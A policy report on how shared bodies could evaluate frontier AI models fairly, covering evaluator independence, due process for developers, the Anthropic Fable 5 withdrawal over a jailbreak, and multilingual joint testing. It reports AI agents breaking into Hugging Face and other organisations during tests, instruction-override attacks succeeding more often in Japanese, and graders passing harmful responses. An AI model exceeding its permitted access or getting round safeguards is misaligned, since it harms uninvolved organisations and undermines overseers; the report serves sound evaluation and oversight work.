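FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains, but a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it. FINRA must file proposed rule changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment. The SEC must approve most of the important changes before they take effect, and it can amend or delete existing rules. The companies' plan includes no public agency with such powers.

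| Question | FINRA | The planned Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves its rules? | The SEC, in most important cases | No public agency |
| Must companies join? | Yes, if they are brokers dealing with the public, with few exceptions | Undecided |
| What can it do to a company that breaks the rules? | Fine, suspend or expel it | Not set out |
| Who hears an appeal? | An internal panel, then the SEC, then a federal court | Not set out |
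| Who governs it? | A board with more public members than industry members | Undecided |

FINRA's penalties are effective because membership is compulsory, so a broker that FINRA expels generally loses the right to deal with the public. A developer that left the Authority could keep selling its models. It might lose some customers who valued the Authority's approval, but customers would value that approval only if they had reason to trust it.

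American courts have treated the SEC's supervision as essential. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The judges thought it was probably unconstitutional to let a private body make the final decision on whether a company could stay in business. An AI authority with no public agency above it could avoid this problem by remaining voluntary, but then it could not impose strong penalties.

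Competition law is another difficulty, because three rivals that agree on when a model is too dangerous to release are also agreeing on when to sell it. Courts have protected some securities industry rules from antitrust claims because the SEC supervises them, but the Authority could not count on similar protection. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that a lawsuit already accuses four developers of illegally agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and slow their improvement. Under the White House accord, signatories will meet regularly to establish safety standards. The accord may allay some antitrust concerns, but because it is voluntary, it offers much weaker protection than a law would.

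FINRA also oversees more than 3,000 firms, so no single firm pays most of its budget or can easily dictate a rule. If three companies founded a body to oversee a market with only a handful of frontier developers, they would have far more influence over it. Even with a regulator like the SEC overseeing it, the Authority would need stricter rules about its board and funding than FINRA has.

The case for the plan is that nothing better may arrive soon. Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, and an industry body can copy a good testing method within weeks. Lehane says that industry standards would complement, not replace, mandatory federal rules. But David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called the voluntary White House accord "no substitute for hard law" and said it left companies a lot of freedom, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon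 Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026).

A voluntary body could delay legislation if politicians conclude that the industry has solved the problem. It could also give them tested standards to write into law. The outcome will depend partly on whether the Authority publishes its methods and results, because legislators need to see the standards before they can adopt them.

Developers can also choose to join only the voluntary schemes that suit them. In November 2026 ten companies, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI, joined six governments in the "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to follow common technical standards. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Meta or Google, although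 Google's partners in planning another voluntary standards body did.

### Who pays independent evaluators

An outside evaluator can be legally independent of a company but depend on it for its next contract. Reuters reported that the signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, an auditor that gives an unwelcome verdict risks being replaced by a more agreeable one.

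The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired private auditors to measure their emissions. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment there with 473 factories between 2009 and 2011. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, when about 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

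The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the central fund achieved by itself. The repeat measurements may have been essential, since they exposed auditors who lied. They would be harder to arrange in AI. Anyone with the right instrument can measure smoke again, but a second evaluator needs access to the same version of a model, and the first evaluator may have used secret methods.

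The non-profit METR deals with the payment problem by not charging developers for its evaluations. It relies on donations, although developers have given it free access to models and computing credits. METR therefore has no paying clients to lose, but it still depends on companies for access, and its donors may lose interest or have views of their own. Few evaluators could raise enough money to work this way.

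There are also few independent experts. According to 李, the Authority's working group discussed several possible scientific advisers, including Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the US testing centre. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list, and being on it implies no wrongdoing. But either of them would have ties to an organisation that the body they advised might have to certify or judge. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave few people who know how to test a frontier model.

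Laws can set minimum conditions for evaluators. In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed two California bills on this. Lehane says one would create a process for designating qualified independent organisations to assess AI risks, and the other would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence. Such rules can bar an auditor from owning shares in its client, but they can't make the client's employees feel free to talk to the auditor.

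### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate how the company's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had let the research groups METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of that incident, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

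The researchers say that OpenAI's reasons were a pretext. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that the company told him verbally he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR. He said that it gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes he was really fired for warning that developers are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. All three feared that the dismissals would discourage their former colleagues from speaking up.

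OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising safety concerns. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports the company's statement that an investigation found the three researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, relays the company's claim that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside analysis firm. OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter and remained committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

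The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not said which information the researchers mishandled, and it may have legal reasons for that. The researchers have described what the company told them, but they may not know everything its investigation found. A company is entitled to protect its secrets even from a well-meaning employee, but it could easily misuse that right against an employee who told an evaluator something embarrassing.

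Either case could have the same effect on other employees. Suppose an engineer at a developer knows that a model behaved strangely in an internal test, and an evaluator asks her whether she has seen anything unusual. If she isn't sure what the company allows her to say, she will probably say little. The evaluator's report will then look complete even though the most important fact is missing.

A shared body could reduce this risk by agreeing with each developer, before an evaluation starts, on a written list of what staff may discuss. The developer would name the employees who will speak to the evaluators and promise not to punish them for discussing anything on the list. If the developer later accused one of them of a breach, someone outside the company would check whether the list covered the information. Developers might object to an outsider interfering in personnel decisions, but the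 check could be limited to that one question, leaving the company free to dismiss people for anything else.

### Safeguards for a shared evaluation body

The simplest safeguard is to give developers no vote on adopting a test, a threshold or a verdict. ICH and the European code both followed this rule. Developers can still influence the draft, however, and big banks won some of their most important arguments about capital rules at that stage. A shared body should therefore also decide who writes the first version. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for American legislation, would have the regulator set standards using industry practice, the government's own technical analysis and independent research. It would also forbid the regulator to lower a standard below a level already set.

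That last rule would make it harder for developers to weaken a test gradually, but it could also lock in a mistake. If a hacking test flagged harmless models because of a scoring error, correcting the error might look like lowering the standard. The body would need an exception for proven errors, with independent researchers deciding whether an error had occurred.

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving such researchers a permanent role. A vetted group within the institutions of the EU's AI Act would maintain and update standards for evaluations. Among other things, the standards would require large enough samples and proof that a model had not seen the test questions in training. Developers could still supply information, but they would not write the standards. A 2023 proposal for an international consortium would instead have brought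 developers and outside evaluators into the same organisation.

Disclosing interests would help members judge the advice they receive. Experts could declare their employers, shares, research grants and recent job offers, and stay out of any verdict on a company they have declared ties to. Developers also have interests in particular tests, so a company that proposes a stricter test could have to report how its own models perform on it and what it would cost to run. If the company's models already pass and its rivals' models fail, members would know to examine the test more closely, though they might still adopt it because it may be a good test.

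Pooling fees would mean that no developer pays its evaluator directly. Hassabis expected an American testing organisation to need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract experts and pay for computing power. Suppose a shared body costs €100 million a year and governments pay half. Five developers pay the rest in proportion to revenue, and the largest earns 60% of their combined total. That developer would contribute €30 million, or 30% of the budget, so the body would still find it hard to ignore a threat to stop paying.

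The body could cap any one developer's contribution at €20 million, which would leave the largest developer's share €10 million short. If the other four had to make up the difference, their combined bill would rise by half, from €20 million to €30 million, and a cap meant to limit the largest company's influence would burden its rivals. It would be better for governments to cover the gap. The fees should also be compulsory, and the body should assign evaluators without asking developers which ones they prefer.

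Smaller developers need seats on the committees that advise on drafts. FINRA reserves three board seats for small firms, one for medium-sized firms and three for large ones, which prevents the biggest brokers from filling every industry seat. An AI body could similarly divide its committee seats by company revenue. It would still have to check small companies' ties to large developers, which invest in startups and supply many of them with models.

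Civil society groups would need money as well as seats. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI lists nine standards bodies and industry forums that it takes part in, including the international committee on AI standards and a foundation that it helped create in 2026. Few charities could send someone to all of them. Open invitations are common, and ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) welcomes industry, government, academia and civil society to new work on frontier risks, but a group that can't spare an expert for months of meetings can make little use of an invitation. The evaluation body could pay for experts' time from the pooled fees, on fixed terms so that it could not cut off a group that criticised it.

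Somebody would still have to choose the groups. An organisation worried about biological weapons and one that fights housing discrimination may want to spend the same test budget on different things, and neither can speak for the whole public. The groups could elect their own representatives for limited terms, which would at least keep the choice away from developers and from officials who might prefer quiet critics.

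None of these safeguards would stop a developer from lobbying its own government, which has a vote. In the ten-member body described earlier, a company could lose every argument in the drafting committee and then ask its host government to oppose the test. The body could make this lobbying more visible by requiring national delegates to disclose their meetings with developers and explain their votes, though a government might still protect its company.

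## What is owed to a developer whose model is judged

Once a shared evaluation body has tested a company's model and announced the result, the company needs a hearing where it can dispute the findings. It may have commented on the draft test, but it could not have addressed results that did not yet exist.

The US Supreme Court distinguished general rules from individual decisions in two tax cases from Denver. In 1908 it held that landowners charged for paving the street outside their properties each had a right to argue in person about their own bill. In 1915 it rejected an owner's claim to a hearing after officials raised the valuation of every property in the city by 40%. Each paving bill depended on facts about one piece of land, whereas the general increase affected everyone alike and voters could punish the politicians responsible.

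Raising the number of attempts in a hacking test from one to 20 affects every developer, so consultation is enough. A finding that one model broke into a simulated hospital network concerns a particular developer, which should get a hearing. But because there are so few frontier developers, a general rule may in practice apply to only one of them. If the body sets a threshold that only one existing model reaches, that model's developer should get a hearing even though the rule doesn't mention it by name.

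### What a hearing involves

Suppose testers report that a model broke into the simulated hospital. Notice means that, before announcing anything, the body tells the developer what the testers think they found and when it will decide. Access to the evidence means giving the developer the record of the run. The developer's engineers might then discover that a tester had left an administrator's password in a file, so the model logged in without breaking anything. They need a chance to reply, and the body has to explain in writing why it accepted or rejected their explanation. People who did not run the test should then review the decision, because the tester who left the password has a reason to play down the mistake.

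The developer also needs the body to protect its secrets, such as source code and unreleased products. The body, in turn, needs to keep its test tasks secret, and the full record of a run reveals them. It could show the record only to a few named employees of the developer who do not train models, and stop using those tasks afterwards. Good tasks are expensive to write, so the body could afford to do this for disputed results but not for every test.

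### How the European Medicines Agency hears a company

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses new medicines for the European Union. Its human medicines committee consists mainly of experts nominated by the member states, and two of them, called rapporteurs, lead each assessment. The committee has up to 210 days to assess an application, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. It sends a first list of questions around day 120 and can send another around day 180. The company can also defend its application in person, at an "oral explanation", before the committee adopts its opinion.

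A drug company that gets a negative opinion from the CHMP, the European Medicines Agency's committee for human medicines, has 15 days to request a re-examination (Practical Neurology, *The CHMP Issues a Negative Opinion for the Approval of Leqembi*, 2024). It then sends its detailed grounds, and the committee appoints new rapporteurs, who have 60 days to reassess the case with their colleagues. The company can present new analyses but not new studies, which stops it from treating the first opinion as a trial run.

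The drug lecanemab went through this procedure in 2024. It slightly slows early Alzheimer's disease but can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. On 25 July the committee recommended refusing it. Over 18 months, patients' scores on an 18-point dementia scale had worsened by 1.21 points with the drug and 1.66 with a placebo (EMA 2024). The committee thought this difference of 0.45 points was too small to justify the risk, which was highest for people with two copies of the ApoE4 gene.

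The company, Eisai, asked for a re-examination and proposed to exclude patients who had two copies. It reanalysed its main study without those 274 patients, leaving 1,521. The benefit was 0.53 points, about the same as before, while the share of treated patients with swelling fell from 12.6% to 8.9% and the share with small bleeds fell from 16.9% to 12.9%. On 14 November the committee, which had also considered submissions from patients, carers and doctors, recommended approval for the narrower group, with regular brain scans and a controlled access programme.

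A company that searches through enough subgroups will find one with good results by chance, so a second opinion based on a subgroup deserves some suspicion. In this case, however, the committee had already identified the patients with two copies as the main concern in July, before Eisai proposed to exclude them. An AI developer could make a similar offer, such as selling a model with strong hacking skills only to verified security companies. The evaluators should check that the restriction addresses the danger they found and that the developer can enforce it.

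Most members of the committee were the same in November as in July, and only the people leading the assessment had changed. This is less independent than an appeal to an outside panel, but outsiders would have needed time to learn the case. EMA also published its reasons in the 342-page *Assessment report Leqembi* (2024), which lets doctors and rival companies check the argument but leaves out Eisai's commercially confidential information.

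The committee cannot authorise a drug. EMA's *Leqembi recommended for treatment of early Alzheimer’s disease* calls the committee's opinion "an intermediary step". The European Commission drafts a decision, consults a committee of the member states, and must give reasons if it departs from the scientific opinion. Its decision binds the whole Union, and the company can challenge it in the EU's courts. Before deciding on lecanemab, the Commission asked the scientific committee whether new safety information changed its opinion and whether the safety conditions were clear enough. According to EMA, the committee replied in February 2025 that its opinion could stand. The Commission authorised the drug that April.

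The re-examination took 16 weeks, during which Eisai could not sell the drug in the EU. A company in that position wants a quick review. If an AI model stays on sale during its review, the developer gains from every week of delay.

### Carbon projects and the missing appeal

The Clean Development Mechanism, created by the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, shows what happens when an international committee judges private companies with weaker procedures. It let investors earn carbon credits by cutting emissions in developing countries. An investor might build a wind farm in China and sell the credits to a European power company that needed them to meet its legal limit on emissions. A project qualified only if it was "additional", meaning it would not have gone ahead without the credits.

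The Executive Board, a UN committee of ten members and ten alternates, decided which projects qualified and how many credits they received. Its members came from governments, but its decisions could determine whether a private investment succeeded or failed. Auditors accredited by the Board checked each project first, and investors generally had to communicate with the Board through them. The lawyers Charlotte Streck and Jolene Lin argued in 2008 that the Board lacked basic due process. Investors complained that it didn't explain its decisions adequately or give them a proper hearing, and that no higher body could correct its mistakes.

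In late 2009 the Board refused to register several Chinese wind farms because it suspected that the authorities had cut the price paid for wind power, which would make projects look as if they needed credits. The investors had not set the price and could hardly explain national energy policy through an auditor. The Board's concern may have been sound, since a government could otherwise have turned ordinary wind farms into a source of credits, but the investors bore the cost of its dispute with a government. An AI developer could be in the same position if evaluators doubted its model's test result because its host government had withheld information.

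Governments asked for proposals on an appeals procedure that December, and negotiators spent years drafting one. They disagreed about who could use it. Investors wanted to contest refusals, while some governments and campaigners thought people harmed by an approved project, such as villagers displaced by a dam, should be able to appeal too. Governments never adopted the procedure. The price of credits had collapsed by the end of 2012, which probably left them little reason to settle the argument.

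Complaints did lead the Board to give fuller reasons, even without an appeals body. The mechanism's successor under the Paris Agreement adopted an appeal and grievance process in 2024, before it had issued any credits. An AI body would also do well to decide who can appeal before it issues its first verdict, while no government knows whose company will need to.

### Step by step under the EU AI Act

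The EU's AI Act already contains a procedure for judging general-purpose models. The table shows its main steps.

| Article | What the Commission can do | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The legal basis and purpose of the request, a deadline, and a warning about fines |
| 92 | Evaluate the model and require access to it, including its source code | The reasons for requiring access, and a deadline |
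| 93 | Require the developer to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Possibly a "structured dialogue", in which it can offer commitments |
| 94 | Apply the procedural safeguards of EU product law | The exact grounds for a measure, a chance to reply, and information about legal remedies |
| 101 | Fine the developer | The preliminary findings, a chance to reply, and full review of the fine by a court |

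The AI Office's requests of August 2026 belong to the first step. The Office can then evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU market. It must consult a board of member states first, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. If the developer then offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This is faster than a contested decision, though a company might accept an unnecessary restriction to avoid months of uncertainty.

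Article 94 takes its safeguards from a 2019 regulation on product safety. Officials must normally give a company at least 10 working days to reply before they act. In urgent cases they can act first, but they must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

The EU AI Act does not spell out a developer's right to see test records before the Commission withdraws its model. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people access to their own file, subject to confidentiality, so a developer would have a strong argument for seeing the records. Officials and their experts must protect the developer's trade secrets.

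The Act also has no equivalent of the medicines agency's new rapporteurs. The office that evaluated the model can prepare the decision against it, and a developer that wants someone else to review the case has to go to court. It has two months to sue, and the measure stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. But when EU judges review a complex technical judgement, such as whether a model's hacking skills pose a serious risk, they usually look for a clear error and do not repeat the assessment. A developer with a technical complaint would therefore benefit more from a second team of evaluators than from a judge.

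### Two American models withdrawn in a day

The United States had no such procedure when it acted against Anthropic in June 2026. On 9 June the company released two versions of its most powerful model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the events using unnamed sources on both sides. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining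 the threat. The same day, the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company said it supports a government power to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

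The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models found the same software flaws as Fable had, and that every model it tested could also write the one demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with what the report contained.

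This evidence favours Anthropic, but the company ran the comparison and gave the report to the expert. The government published no assessment to compare with it. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's testing centre. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. CAISI could have thought so and still considered one bypass dangerous, and written reasons from 12 June would show whether it did.

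The legal basis was also uncertain. The letter used an "is informed" notice, which lets the department tell one company privately that it needs an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet it covered all foreign nationals and did not identify a military use. It is unclear whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question, since the user never receives the model. Rozenshtein found the general legal framework plausible, but he noted that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted existing law went that far.

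Anthropic might have been able to appeal within the Commerce Department. Under BIS's *Part 756*, a company has 45 days to ask the Under Secretary, now Kessler, to reconsider an action by his bureau. He must give written reasons but can refuse a hearing, and the restriction stays in force unless he suspends it. The rules don't list "is informed" letters among the actions a company cannot appeal, but they don't expressly make them appealable either. This letter came from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, so Kessler would have been reviewing his superior's decision.

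Courts offered little more. The statute, as published by govinfo, exempts most export-control decisions from the general US law on public comment, hearings and judicial review. If a case reaches court, the government can show classified evidence to the judge without the company present. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal court to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that Legion dropped the suit once access returned, so that case produced no ruling on whether the order was lawful.

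Anthropic and the government settled the dispute by negotiation. The company trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), and on 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the controls. Anthropic promised federal testers expanded early access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. These commitments may improve safety, but Anthropic's consent is weak evidence that the process was fair, because a company that had just lost its newest models was in a poor position to refuse.

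The episode also changed what "voluntary" testing means in the United States. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit their models if they do not follow the path in the June executive order. One person told Axios this was effectively a licensing regime. Other developers could not tell from a private letter what would bring them the same treatment. An official said that no other model surpassed the bar set by Mythos, yet the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggested that the department publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would end the restriction, and how likely other models were to have the same weakness. The department could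 probably have done so without describing the jailbreak.

Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure how far a jailbreak takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others could find the technique. A published scale would have given both sides something definite to argue about in June. But a shared body would have to do the scoring, because Amazon reported the jailbreak, invests in the company it reported, and is now helping to write the scale.

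### People harmed by a test

A test can also harm people who have no part in it. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken unauthorised actions during testing. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also broke into other organisations during tests that summer. An organisation broken into this way has not agreed to take part in the test and may not know about the break-in.

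The evaluators owe the victim an immediate warning and a record of what the agent did on its systems, so that it can find the damage. They may be tempted to wait because the news would embarrass them and the developer, or because the record may reveal secret test tasks. The victim needs only the part of the record that concerns its own systems, and a fixed deadline, such as 24 hours from discovery, would make delay harder to excuse.

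The victim also needs someone to pay for repairs. The fault may lie with the evaluators, if they left an internet connection open, or with the developer, if it gave them wrong information about the model. Working out who is at fault could take months. A shared body could pay the victim first, from insurance or a reserve fund, and later recover the money from the developer if the developer was responsible.

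International organisations can usually avoid such claims because they have immunity from national courts. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed about 10,000 people. The UN refused to consider the victims' claims for compensation, and in 2016 an American appeals court upheld its immunity. An AI body's charter could waive immunity for damage caused by tests, or send claims to an independent panel whose awards the body must pay. Governments may dislike open-ended liability, but they could cap it through insurance. Without such an arrangement, a hospital damaged by an international test could be worse off than one damaged by a private company.

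### When a decision cannot wait

Appeals take time, and a dangerous model can do harm before an appeal is decided. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), people can copy them, and the body cannot get those copies back later. A body that had to finish every hearing before acting would sometimes act too late.

The body can restrict the model first and hear the developer immediately afterwards, as EU product law allows. This power differs from making an emergency rule for all developers because it concerns one model and depends on facts that the developer may be able to disprove within days. One possible timetable follows.

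| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| At once | The body restricts the model and gives the developer a written summary of the evidence |
| Within 2 days | The developer sees the test record and sends its first reply |
| By day 7 | Different testers repeat the test |
| By day 10 | People who did not order the restriction confirm, change or lift it, with written reasons |
| Day 21 | The restriction ends unless the body has made a full decision |

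An appeal would not lift the restriction by itself, so the developer would gain nothing by prolonging it. The expiry date gives the body a similar reason not to delay. In Anthropic's case, a repeat test by day 7 could have shown whether weaker models found the same flaws. The second team would still have to allow for chance, since the same model can pass a test one day and fail it the next.

The restriction should be as narrow as the evidence allows. Lutnick's later clearance of Mythos for trusted partners shows that a partial restriction was possible, though officials may not have had time to work one out on the first day. Before a launch, a body could agree with the developer on several levels of restriction, such as blocking security-related requests or serving only verified customers.

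Some evidence will have to stay secret even from the developer. British courts deal with this in national security cases by appointing special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the person affected. They generally cannot discuss the evidence with that person, so they may miss an innocent explanation that only he or she knows. If the secret evidence were a test result, the advocate would also need a security-cleared technical expert.

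Even a short restriction is expensive if it is imposed by mistake. If a developer with annual turnover of €20 billion earned a quarter of it from the restricted model, it would lose nearly €14 million a day, or about €250 million over 18 days. The developer may not recover that loss even if it wins an appeal. In 2001 the European Commission blocked the French company Schneider Electric from merging with its rival Legrand. An EU court annulled the decision a year later, partly because the Commission had not clearly told Schneider about one of its objections. Schneider sold Legrand anyway, and in 2009 the Court of Justice rejected most of its claim for damages.

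If an evaluation body had to compensate developers for every honest mistake, it might hesitate to restrict a dangerous model. It could instead pay only when it had failed to follow its own procedure, for example by withholding the test record or missing the deadline for a second test. The body could then avoid paying by following its rules, even if its testers turned out to be wrong.

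## Making test results from different countries comparable

Repeating a test can settle a dispute only if both teams measured the same thing. Suppose an evaluation body sets a threshold of 50% on a set of hacking tasks and restricts a model that completed 62% of them. A second team then tests the same model and gets 45%. The model may be less capable than it first appeared, or the second team may have run the test differently. The developer's sales depend on which explanation is right.

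Many small choices in how a test is run can change a model's score. Testers write the prompt, the instructions the model receives, and a clearer prompt can raise the score. They also decide which tools an agent may use, how long it may work, and whether one success in several attempts counts as a pass. The answers may be marked by a person, a fixed rule or another AI model. The language of the test matters too, since the same model may do worse in Telugu than in English. Testers also put different amounts of effort into elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to bring out a model's full ability. A team with two weeks to do this will often record a lower score than a team with three months.

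The Network has published three joint exercises that show how much these choices matter. Its members ran them to improve their methods, not to decide whether any model was safe to release.

### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (2024) reports their scores on school maths problems and on a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, which show whether a model invents answers.

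| Institute | Maths problems (% correct) | Reading test (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The first maths scores differed by more than five points, although all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The teams shared their code and records and traced the gap to the settings for how the software picked the final answer out of a response and how long a response could be. A model that reaches the length limit before stating its answer gets no credit, however good its reasoning was. After the correction, Singapore's score was within 0.2 points of the American one.

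The reading scores differed for another reason. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed prompts, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. Neither approach was wrong. The American score is a better guide to what a determined user could get from the model, and the British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get. The determined user matters more for a hacking threshold, because attackers also refine their prompts.

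The pilot was an easy case because the tests were public and the teams met every week. A secret benchmark, like the American one for hacking, would have left the other teams with no code to compare.

### Ten languages and an automated grader

The second exercise, which the Network summarised in February 2025, tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. Nine members took part in the language tests. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, and Singapore ran them on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. A third AI model judged whether each response was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its judgements.

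*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results but doesn't identify which model got which score. On average, people found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against attempts to override instructions. Japan's team found that such attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

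The automated grader disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese responses, 15.0% of Telugu and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. The rate was between 6% and 9% for Farsi, French and Korean, and 5% or below for the other four languages. In the most common type of disagreement, a model began with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the grader accepted the response because of the warning.

Such disagreements could change a verdict. In one set of 400 Japanese responses, people judged 81 unacceptable, while the grader flagged 41 of those 81 and no others. The failure rate was therefore about 20% according to people and 10% according to the grader, so a threshold of 15% would have produced opposite verdicts on the same responses.

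Human judgement was also an imperfect standard. Only one person marked the Telugu responses. The Japanese team noted that annotators could see which model had written a response and what the grader had decided, which may have influenced them. French and English annotators sometimes disagreed about answers with nearly the same content.

The law also differed between countries. One prompt concerned copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which expired in Canada in 2016 but lasts until the end of 2035 in Britain. Helping someone copy the poem may therefore count as a failure in Britain but be acceptable in Canada. A shared body could remove such prompts or grade the responses under one stated law, but it would need people who know each country to find them.

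Members also tested Mistral Large on hacking tasks, with Britain running the main tests. This time they agreed on the prompts before starting. The Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits this with speeding up the review, because nobody had to reconcile different methods afterwards.

### Testing agents

Nine members, all except the United States, took part in the third exercise, which dealt with agents. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) gives the publication date as 17 July 2025. The full report is Seah, Zheng and colleagues' *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026).

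Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models worked as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email and banking software. To pass, an agent had to refuse a malicious request or complete a harmless one without doing damage. According to human annotators, one model passed 46% of the time on average and the other 23%.

Automated graders disagreed with people more often about agents than about conversations, though the comparison is rough because the two exercises used different models and tasks. With agents, one grader disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and another in 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives averages of about 23% and 28%. In most languages the graders were more lenient than people. For example, when a task asked an agent to move money from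 stolen accounts into a personal one, the graders classified the request as harmless.

Some passes had little to do with safety. Agents working in Farsi often failed to operate their tools, so they could not finish a harmful task even when they tried. Canada's team, which analysed the Farsi results, expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it. France's team added that a single pass rate was hard to interpret because success meant something different in each type of task. The report also gives two English pass rates for the same model, 57.1% in the Farsi section and 60% in the French section, perhaps because the two teams treated unscorable tasks differently.

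Britain led a separate set of hacking tests with Australia and the EU AI Office. The testers gave two other models ten attempts at each of 119 tasks and changed one setting at a time.

| Setting | Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Length of work | Limit doubled from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of text) | Almost none |
| Prompt | Extra instructions on how to reason | No significant effect |
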